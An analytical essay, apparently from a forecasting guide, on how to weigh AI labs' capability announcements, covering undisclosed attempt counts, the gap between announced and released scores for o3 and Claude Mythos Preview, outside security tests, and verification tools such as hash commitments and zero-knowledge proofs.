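OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances in August 2026 without saying how many problems it had tried. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent similar sums on without success. In a comment quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics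 Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems "without success", but he gave no number. theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems. That would be a success rate of 2%, though a forecaster should not put much weight on a rumour.

The company did say how many problems it had tried for its next large release. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed, or about 9%. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions therefore cover about 6% of the problems tried.

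The 372 is a better count of successes than the 722, because one problem can have several manuscripts. Even the 372 are not fully independent. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* recounts that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one also affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either could invalidate it too.

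With 4,000 tries, chance alone would move the measured success rate by only about half a percentage point. The larger uncertainty is what the 4,000 problems were. A week before the release, AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians, recommended that labs releasing many results at once explain how they chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve (*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, 2026). OpenAI consulted the group and published the total, but it has not said which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

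The choice of problems could bias the 9% in either direction. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems that the company left out. The bias could run the other way if the model posed some of the problems itself, because it might favour those it can solve. Several mathematicians suspect that it posed some, because the questions were so specific or ran against what experts believed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer a question about this.

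Success rates from different sets of problems are therefore hard to compare. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Google DeepMind's success rate on Erdős problems was 2.5% (9 out of 353). These figures are not a ranking of the models, because some sets of problems may have been much harder than others.

A count of the problems tried can also leave out repeated attempts at the same problem. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating such statements as unverified until other people can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If the problems were equally hard and the company had run the model 20 times on each without disclosing it, a success rate of 9% per problem would mean about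 0.5% per run.

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed how many runs its new model had made in a search for security flaws in the operating system OpenBSD (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). The most serious flaw it found was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but the team had made a thousand runs for just under $20,000 in total. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because the team could not have known in advance which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was probably a few hundred dollars.

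The same correction applies to the October mathematics release. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average published result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the failed attempts took just as long, the company used the equivalent of about 32 hours for each of the 372 successes.

Knowing the number of attempts is especially useful when a developer gives an older model the same number. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source software. Mythos Preview took full control of ten targets, while the older Opus 4.6 never did. If Opus 4.6 had the same success rate and the runs were independent, it would have had only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing every time. So although Mythos Preview failed thousands of times, the comparison is strong evidence that it is better than Opus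 4.6 at taking control of these targets.

Selection can affect an estimate even when the developer gives a sample size, as other figures from the same work show. Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports of security flaws and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. If that rate holds for the remaining reports, the model would have found over a thousand more critical flaws. But Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

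### What to assume when no denominator is given

A forecaster should not assume that a lab made only one attempt just because it mentions only one success. Filling the gap with an average of the numbers that other developers disclose is also unsafe, because developers rarely omit figures at random. Similarly, in a sample of 62 AI systems, Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found that estimates of training compute were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems and for none of the 35 open ones. A lab whose model solved nearly everything it tried would have an obvious reason to disclose its success rate.

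The cost of an attempt helps a forecaster estimate how many were made. When attempts are cheap and suitable problems are plentiful, as with Erdős problems or software flaws, a forecaster should expect hundreds or thousands of attempts. Much smaller numbers are plausible when each attempt is expensive. *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes problem in September took more than 10,000 agents and 88 hours. Few labs would repeat that for hundreds of problems. If outsiders set a fixed exam, the number of problems is known, but the number of model variants tested may not be.

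The forecaster can then average over the plausible numbers of attempts. In the running example, suppose the lab is equally likely to have tried all ten tasks or just one, picked at random. The announcement raises the probability that it tried all ten from 50% to 80%, because a lab that tries ten tasks is much more likely to have a success to announce. The probability of the fast world is then 52%, compared with 66% if the lab certainly tried one task and 48% if it certainly tried ten. A forecaster with no idea how the lab behaves could give the range from 48% to 66%.

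If the lab announces one success whenever it has any, even a huge number of attempts can only shrink the update towards zero, so the announcement should not lower the forecaster's probability of the fast world. Lowering it would make sense only with some information about failures, for example if the lab normally announces every success and this time announced very few.

The undisclosed number of attempts matters much less when a weaker system would almost never succeed. Suppose that a strong system solves a certain kind of problem on 1% of tries and a weak system on 0.0001%. A success on a single try favours the strong system by 10,000 to 1. With 100 tries the ratio is still about 6,300 to 1, because the weak system would almost certainly have failed all of them. The weak system would need about a million tries to have a good chance of success. Unless the lab could have made close to that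 many, the announcement remains strong evidence for the strong system.

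## How have developers' claims fared once outsiders could test them?

A forecaster can estimate a developer's reliability from what outsiders found when they tested its earlier claims. The fullest records concern two models. OpenAI announced scores for o3 about four months before releasing it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners and testers. In both cases, people who argued over whether a claim was true were sometimes looking at different versions of the model.

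### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of 300 research-level problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days (Our World in Data, *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models*, 2026). Epoch AI, which created the test, published its own results for the released model on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, *OpenAI’s o3*, 2025). It found that the model solved about 10% of the problems (Gülen, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, 2025).

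The two figures came from different problem sets. OpenAI's had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. The difference in sets probably does not explain the whole gap. Scoring 10% on 290 problems means solving about 29. If all 180 of OpenAI's problems were among the 290, the released model could have solved at most about 29 of them, or 16%.

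The rest of the gap probably comes from the model and its computing power. Results from a second test, ARC-AGI-1, support this explanation. The test is a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, independently tested the December version. That version scored 76% within the usual cost limit and 88% with 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The released model scored only 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

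OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the model it released was different from the one it had shown in December. The released model had less computing power available for each question, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the December model on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model on it directly.

When ARC Prize tested the released model at its high setting, the model answered only 37 of 100 tasks, and 82% of those answers were correct. If the missing answers count as failures, the score is 30%. ARC Prize noticed that earlier answers were more often correct, so the 37 tasks were not a fair sample, and it kept the result off its leaderboard.

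The released model's score was about 40% of the announced score on FrontierMath, and between 47% and 70% of it on ARC-AGI-1, depending on the settings compared. Anyone who took OpenAI's 25% on FrontierMath as a forecast of what customers would get was badly wrong. These results don't show that the 25% was false, and the company's December results also included a lower FrontierMath score close to the one Epoch AI later measured.

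Forecasters also had reason to be wary of the FrontierMath figure before anyone tested the released model. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems, and Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not been clear enough about its relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI also has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

In the running example, the lab's announcement that its hidden system did T raised the probability that the system can do T from 26% to 78%. Suppose the lab later releases a version that cannot do T. If half of released versions lose an ability like this, and a system that never had the ability would yield a failing version 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53. The failure is therefore fairly weak evidence against the lab's report, and it lowers the probability that the hidden system could do T to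 65%.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview concerned computer security. Carlini and colleagues wrote that, when a user directed it to, the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) in every major operating system and web browser. They also said it had found thousands of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities it found had no fix yet, so Anthropic kept the details secret and published hash commitments for some of them.

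The third claim compared Mythos Preview with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the test used 50 flaws with five attempts at each, so Mythos Preview succeeded in 72% of 250 trials. Every trial started from a known crash, and the test left out some of Firefox's protections. Anthropic designed and ran the test, and nobody outside the company has repeated it.

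Anthropic withheld the model from the public but let about 50 partners in its Project Glasswing use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Outsiders therefore had much more evidence about it than they usually have about an unreleased system.

### Attacks on practice networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on exercises in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best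 model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the testers had already given it access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of a network that controls industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

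The institute had tested an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, which the institute received later, finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. The early checkpoint had finished the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the rise to 6 could easily be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. But no model had finished the second network before, so the newer checkpoint is probably stronger.

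The difference between checkpoints also explains part of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the early checkpoint, and many people concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that some of the early comparisons used this checkpoint, while Anthropic's partners received the stronger one. Here, outsiders tested a weaker model because they tested too early, whereas OpenAI had released a weaker o3 than the one it announced.

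### Building exploits

Two new benchmarks gave a better test of the claim about exploits. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A program scores each attempt. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached the top level, full control of the engine's process, on 21 of the 41. The only other model to reach that level did so on two flaws, with the help of a proprietary set-up.

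The second benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 known flaws in many programs. With a two-hour limit per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Including successes that used a flaw other than the intended one, the totals are 226 and 36.

These checks were only partly independent. Academic groups led the development of both benchmarks, but Anthropic supported that work, and its staff ran the Mythos Preview trials and wrote up the results. For ExploitBench, Anthropic gave the transcripts to the researchers, who verified the results. That makes an invented score unlikely, though Anthropic still controlled the runs.

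Mythos Preview stayed well ahead of Opus 4.6 outside Anthropic's own test, but by a smaller factor. It had about 90 times as many successes as Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Firefox test and about 10 times as many on ExploitGym, or about 6 times as many if exploits that used a flaw other than the assigned one are counted. Its success rate also fell, from 72% to 17%. Much of that drop reflects harder or impossible tasks, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the required kind of exploit. The Firefox ratio is also unstable because Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in that test. Anthropic was right about which model was better, but the figure of 90 would be a poor guide to how much better it is on other software.

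Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks and also found that the version given to partners was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

### Finding vulnerabilities

Critics had more success challenging the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws. Within two days of the announcement, the security company AISLE had given small, cheap models the relevant code for some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight models recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had highlighted. Only one fully explained the subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

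AISLE had done much of the models' searching by isolating the faulty function and explaining what the surrounding code did. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt also pointed to the operation that caused it. Fort says the experiment did not test whether small models could search a whole codebase unaided or build a working exploit.

A reader then suggested testing the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, and AISLE did so with six of them, three times each. They flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. An alarm was therefore only 1.5 times as likely with the flaw as without it, which made it weak evidence of a flaw. Three of the six models flagged both versions every time, so their alarms provided no evidence.

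Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models much less help. In its *Needles and haystacks* (2026), each model had eight attempts to find each of two flaws, one in FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD, in the whole file that contained it. No model fully identified either flaw, though GPT-5.4 came fairly close on FreeBSD in two attempts. The models did far better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro all identified the right kind of flaw in the FreeBSD function every time. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 explained the flaw fully in one attempt and mostly in the other seven, while Gemini missed it every time.

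Another vendor, Vidoc Security, used a method in between. It told each model which file to examine, but had the model divide the file into parts and then had a separate copy of the model inspect each part. According to Vidoc's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 never found it. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in the cryptography library Botan every time, but had only partial success on two other flaws.

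The same public model missed one flaw in all eight of Semgrep's attempts but found it in all three of the second company's, apparently mainly because the second company organised the search better. This weakens the claim that such discoveries needed Mythos Preview but doesn't refute it, because both companies already knew which file to look in. Semgrep's failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Mythos Preview might have failed eight times in a row too. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, spread over many files, and did not say how many of them covered the right file but missed the flaw.

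The security company XBOW ran a fairer comparison, because it gave all the models the same tasks. It tested them on versions of open-source web applications that each had a known flaw. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. However, Mythos Preview was not the best model on XBOW's benchmarks at the same estimated cost. It was also less accurate than Opus 4.6 at judging whether a command was safe to run (78% against 81%).

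Anthropic quoted XBOW's praise in its May update but left out the result on cost. Both are true, but forecasters should use the result without a cost limit to estimate what the best available system can do, and the result on cost to estimate how much damage or benefit to expect from a fixed budget.

### Firefox and cURL

Results from real software projects seemed to conflict. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mozilla credited AI with finding 271 of the flaws, including 180 of high severity. Anthropic says Mozilla found the 271 while testing Mythos Preview.

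Mozilla had used Mythos Preview and could judge the flaws in its own browser, so the 271 flaws are strong evidence that the model finds real ones. They are weaker evidence that it finds more than other models would. Mozilla fixed 152 other flaws that month, about seven times its monthly average for 2025, so something besides Mythos Preview must have changed, perhaps the number of people looking or their use of other tools. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits "other AI models".

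The same problem affects broader statistics. Across 21 large organisations, published flaws of high or critical severity were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, so some of the rise would probably have happened if the partners had spent as much on an older model.

Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, but only one was real, and its severity was low. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. cURL is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its developers had already used several AI scanners on it. In his *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), Stenberg dates the improvement in the security reports cURL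 receives to around March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model.

If earlier tools had already found nearly every flaw in cURL, we would expect a single finding however good the new model was. The result is therefore little evidence of how well Mythos Preview would do on less thoroughly checked code. But it counts against the idea that the model can find a large class of flaws that other tools cannot detect, because cURL would be a good place for such flaws to turn up.

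The four security companies that tested Anthropic's claim about finding flaws all had something to sell. AISLE and Vidoc offer rival systems, so they gain if customers believe the choice of model matters little. Semgrep's conclusion, that models work better after a conventional tool has narrowed the search, also suits its business. XBOW tested the model at Anthropic's invitation and sells a service that uses such models. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who reportedly advises AISLE, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that it was "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models.

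Some of the results went against the testers' interests, and a forecaster can give these more weight than the headline conclusions. AISLE published the false alarms that weakened its own argument, and XBOW reported that the model was expensive and sometimes had poor judgement, even though Anthropic had invited XBOW to test it. Several companies also published their prompts or full results, so readers can check the tests without trusting the testers.

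### Were the thousands of findings real?

When Anthropic said in April that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, outsiders had almost no way to check. By 22 May, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 91% to be real, but only 62% to be both real and high or critical.

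The model's severity ratings did worse here than in April's much smaller sample of 198, where experts agreed exactly with 89% of the ratings. Even the later sample may be too favourable. Help Net Security reports a warning from the security company Echo that the reviewed findings were probably not chosen at random.

The software's maintainers rated the flaws lower still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the launch. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. In an earlier group of 27 published flaws, only one of the eight that Claude had rated critical kept that rating. Maintainers might prefer lower ratings for their own software, but they know better how people use it. For example, one flaw that Claude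 called critical could harm only systems where the attacker already held a privileged credential.

Garrity, who works for the security data company VulnCheck, also doubts the claimed share of real flaws, because the ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. That comparison is probably too harsh, because 77% of the ledger's 2,736 findings were still waiting for a fix or some other outcome, and only 9% had been withdrawn. Maintainers may be able to dismiss a mistaken report faster than they can fix a real flaw, which would make withdrawals look too common at first. The discrepancies between Anthropic's own figures are harder to excuse. Its dashboard showed 421 fixed findings, more than twice the ledger's total.

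The number of findings that outsiders can inspect has grown slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects (Coopersmith 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By the time of Garrity's review, the ledger listed just over 10% of roughly 26,000 findings. Anthropic's partners separately claim to have found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their own software, but there is no public list of these. Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses that complaint for open-source software, but not for the partners' findings.

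Still, the April claim has partly held up. If 62% of the 6,202 findings are as serious as the model rated them, there are nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Even by the maintainers' stricter standard, there would probably be more than 3,000. It was therefore fair to claim "thousands" of flaws, but many of them should not have been called "critical".

### What later versions showed

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, on 9 June 2026 and described it as only modestly better at security tasks. On simulated attacks by the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%, according to figures from Anthropic that Epoch AI collected. Mythos 5's results fit the earlier claim of a large lead over the Opus models and, unlike o3's, did not come from a weakened product.

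Mythos did much worse in a later test by a vendor, Semgrep, which looked at one kind of flaw, where a program lets users reach records that belong to somebody else. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranks Mythos, running inside Anthropic's own security product, 15th out of 17 by the share of known flaws it found. An open-weight model did better at $4.29 a run. But Semgrep graded Mythos differently from the others, and Anthropic's product looks for many kinds of flaw at once, so the ranking isn't reliable. The test does show that a model can lead at building exploits and still do poorly on a common type of flaw.

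### How self-reported scores differ from independent ones

Developers and outside testers often count success differently. OpenAI reports the share of its own simulated networks that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, while AISI's main figures are averages over single attempts. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would solve a task at least once in 16 attempts 81% of the time, so a developer could accurately report 81% where an outside tester would report 10%.

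Reporting standards could remove much of this confusion. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed one such standard, STREAM, in 2025 for tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under it, developers would report how they built and graded a test, which model version they used, how they got its best performance and what human or other baseline they compared it with. If OpenAI had reported these details in December 2024, readers would have known that the o3 scores might not carry over to the released model.

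Many scores in Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks come from developers' own reports. The index can correct for differences in difficulty between tests, but not for a developer running its own model more carefully than a rival's.

The AI record is too short to show how much interested parties usually exaggerate. Drug trials have a longer record, and American companies had to register them with the regulator before the results were known. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 registered trials of antidepressants with the published versions. The regulator judged 51% of the trials to be positive, but 94% of those in the journals looked positive. The published effects were also about a third larger on average than those in the regulator's data. The companies published nearly all the positive trials, but left most of the others unpublished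 or presented them as positive.

The comparison suggests that even fairly honest individual results can add up to a misleading picture. AI developers do not have to register their tests in advance, so the gap could be wider for AI. On the other hand, a drug's measured effect is an average over many patients and can change a lot if a few trials are missing, whereas a proof remains valid and an exploit still works however many failures the developer hides.

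### From a track record to a likelihood ratio

If a forecaster finds that 10% of a developer's past announcements were wrong, that figure corresponds to the 22% in the running example, which is the chance that the lab's system cannot do T after the lab announces that it can. It would be a mistake to use the 10% in place of the 0.06, which is the probability that the lab announces success if its system cannot do T.

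To get a likelihood ratio, the forecaster divides the odds that an announcement is right by the prior odds. If the prior is 26% and the past claims concerned tasks as demanding as T, a 10% failure rate gives a ratio of (90 / 10) ÷ (26 / 74), or about 26. A 40% failure rate gives about 4. A perfect record on easy tasks is weak evidence for a claim about a hard one, because even an unreliable developer would usually be right about the easy ones.

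A short record also leaves a lot of doubt. A developer whose claims fail one time in ten would still have a 35% chance of getting ten out of ten right, and one whose claims fail one time in five would have an 11% chance. The record is probably too favourable as well, since developers have some control over which claims outsiders can test and can keep a system hidden if they doubt a result.

The table gives rough discounts. They come from very few cases, so a forecaster should change them as more claims are tested.

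| Claim | Outside check | Verdict | Discount for similar claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 solves about 25% of FrontierMath | Released model scored about 10% on a larger set | Not shown to be false, but a poor guide to the product | Expect a released version to keep 40% to 70% of the score |
| o3 scores 76% to 88% on ARC-AGI-1 | Test's operator measured the preview itself; released model scored 41% to 53% | True of the preview | None for the hidden system; the same cut for the product |
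| Mythos Preview is far better than Opus 4.6 at building exploits | ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Held up, with a smaller lead | Accept the direction; divide a very large ratio by about 10 |
| It is a leap ahead at finding flaws | Tests by six companies or projects, with mixed results | Better than older models, but by an unclear amount | Treat as weak evidence until rivals get the same budget and set-up |
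| It has found thousands of severe flaws | Reviews by security firms and maintainers | Mostly real, often less severe | Keep 90% of the total and 55% to 60% of the severe ones |

Most of these discounts reduce the size of a claim without changing its probability. If the lab in the running example says its system succeeds on 60% of tasks like T, someone forecasting the public version's success rate should expect 24% to 42%. Someone forecasting what the lab itself can do should start from 60%, then allow for the chance that the report is wrong and for unreported attempts.

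## What can be checked without access to the system?

Developers can let outsiders check a claim while keeping the model hidden. The methods range from publishing a fingerprint of a secret document, which establishes very little, to letting outsiders test the model.

### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. With a good one, changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files with the same string. A developer can therefore publish the string now and the file months later. Anyone can then hash the file, and a matching string shows that the file has not changed. The contents have to be hard to guess, because if the file contained only "yes" or "no", a reader could hash both words and see which one matched.

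In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published 15 of these hash commitments for flaws and exploits found by Mythos Preview, nearly all in software that had no fix yet. The 15 included two browser exploits and a way past a phone's lock screen. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's makers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files "could be empty", because readers can't tell from a hash what a file contains.

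A lab with no result can hash an empty file, so the hash is not direct evidence of a result. Promising to reveal the file by a certain date makes a lie much easier to expose, though it does not prevent honest mistakes. In the running example, if half of the 0.06 chance of a false announcement comes from lies and the promise deters all of them, the likelihood ratio doubles to 20, and the probability that the system can do T rises from 78% to 88%.

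It is unclear whether Anthropic has revealed all 15 documents. In mid-July the post still showed only hashes, but the deadline was 20 August even for flaws reported by 7 April. Some of the flaws are probably public by now. On 2 November, Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard included a flaw in Firecracker, a program for running virtual computers, that closely resembles one the April post described without naming the product. But describing the same flaw does not fulfil the commitment, because only the original document will produce the original hash. The dashboard does not link its entries to the April hashes.

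The dashboard has its own ledger of 7,349 hashes. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each is the hash of a document that gives details of a flaw, such as its location, its severity and how to reproduce it. Readers can download the document and check it once the disclosure period ends. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Independent proof of a date therefore requires a copy of the ledger that somebody else saved at the time.

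Hash commitments can also hide selection. Someone could hash all 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses, reveal only the correct one afterwards and appear to have predicted it. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash from the ledger and marking the entries it withdraws. However, outsiders can't tell when two hashes stand for the same flaw, because different descriptions of it have unrelated hashes. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because it found that many reported flaws were duplicates.

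### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof shows that the program ran and produced 5, but doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google used this method in March 2026 for a claim about quantum computers. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced two quantum circuits (sequences of operations for a quantum computer) that could break the cryptography protecting most cryptocurrencies. They estimated that either circuit could run in minutes on a future machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number previously thought necessary. Google withheld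 the circuits to avoid helping attackers and published zero-knowledge proofs that it had them.

The proofs covered only one step of the attack. For each circuit, a program tested this step on 9,024 random inputs and counted the qubits and operations it needed. A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing every test. If the program worked correctly, the proofs were therefore strong evidence that Google had circuits that could perform this step with the stated numbers of qubits and operations. The announcement's estimates of physical qubits and running time also depended on assumptions about future hardware, which the proofs did not test.

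The testing program had errors. Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof of a circuit that supposedly needed fewer qubits than either of Google's, less than half as many operations, and none of the most resource-intensive kind. Google's verification software accepted it. Trail of Bits had found the errors and written an input that made the program miscount, and did not have a better circuit. A count of zero would have made readers suspicious, but the same errors would have allowed a more plausible number.

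Google repaired the program, and *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) notes the repair in a revision dated 15 April. Trail of Bits said that the errors did not affect Google's scientific claims. An ordinary circuit would have been unlikely to trigger the errors by accident. Readers could therefore rely on the original proofs only if they trusted Google not to attack its own software, and those readers had the least need of a proof.

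Anyone can now check that circuits needing so few resources exist. About two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in France, published circuits with similar requirements. His circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and about 11% fewer of the resource-intensive operations (Ivezic, 2026, *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*).

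Gidney (2026) writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the Google team had not expected its secret to last the year, because an earlier paper of theirs already contained the key technique. Gidney, who found the original improvement, adds that knowing a solution exists can help other people find it, and now favours open publication. If other secrets last no longer than this one, a forecaster may be able to check a withheld result after a few months even if the developer never releases it.

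An AI developer could use the same method to prove that it has a proof of a stated theorem, or code that breaks a stated cipher. The public has no comparable evidence for the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December.

Outsiders can also test a practical attack more simply, by generating new key pairs, keeping the private keys secret and asking the developer to recover them. If the developer succeeds, it shows that it can break keys of that size, without having to reveal its method. Using 20 keys would also give a success rate, which a single published example can't provide.

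### Published outputs

Publishing the output lets outsiders examine the result itself, but some outputs are much easier to check than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained the difference on the blog Cryptography Engineering in July 2026, using two attacks that Mythos Preview had found and Anthropic had just published.

One attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that lets the holder of a secret key prove that a message is theirs. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), experts had thought recovering a key for a small version of HAWK would take about 2^64 steps. The attack needs about 2^38 steps, or 67 million times fewer.

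Anthropic published code for the HAWK attack. It runs in a few hours on a weakened version of the scheme that HAWK's designers provided as a challenge. Anyone who recovers a key with the code knows that the attack works on that version, because a faulty attack would have almost no chance of guessing the right key. The attack is still too slow to run on full-size keys, so the claim that it halves their strength depends on a mathematical argument that experts have to check.

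The other attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened to 7 of its usual 10 rounds of scrambling. Anthropic says the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. But it would still take about 2^89 operations, so nobody can run it, and Green thought it was unclear how real the improvement was. Mythos Preview found the method in a week. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

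A forecaster should expect a lower rate of false claims for results that anyone can check by running them than for those only a specialist can judge. Green warns that even models good at producing real results are "much better" at producing misleading ones that look real. If the developer's own staff need a month to check a result, an announcement made sooner may well contain an error they missed.

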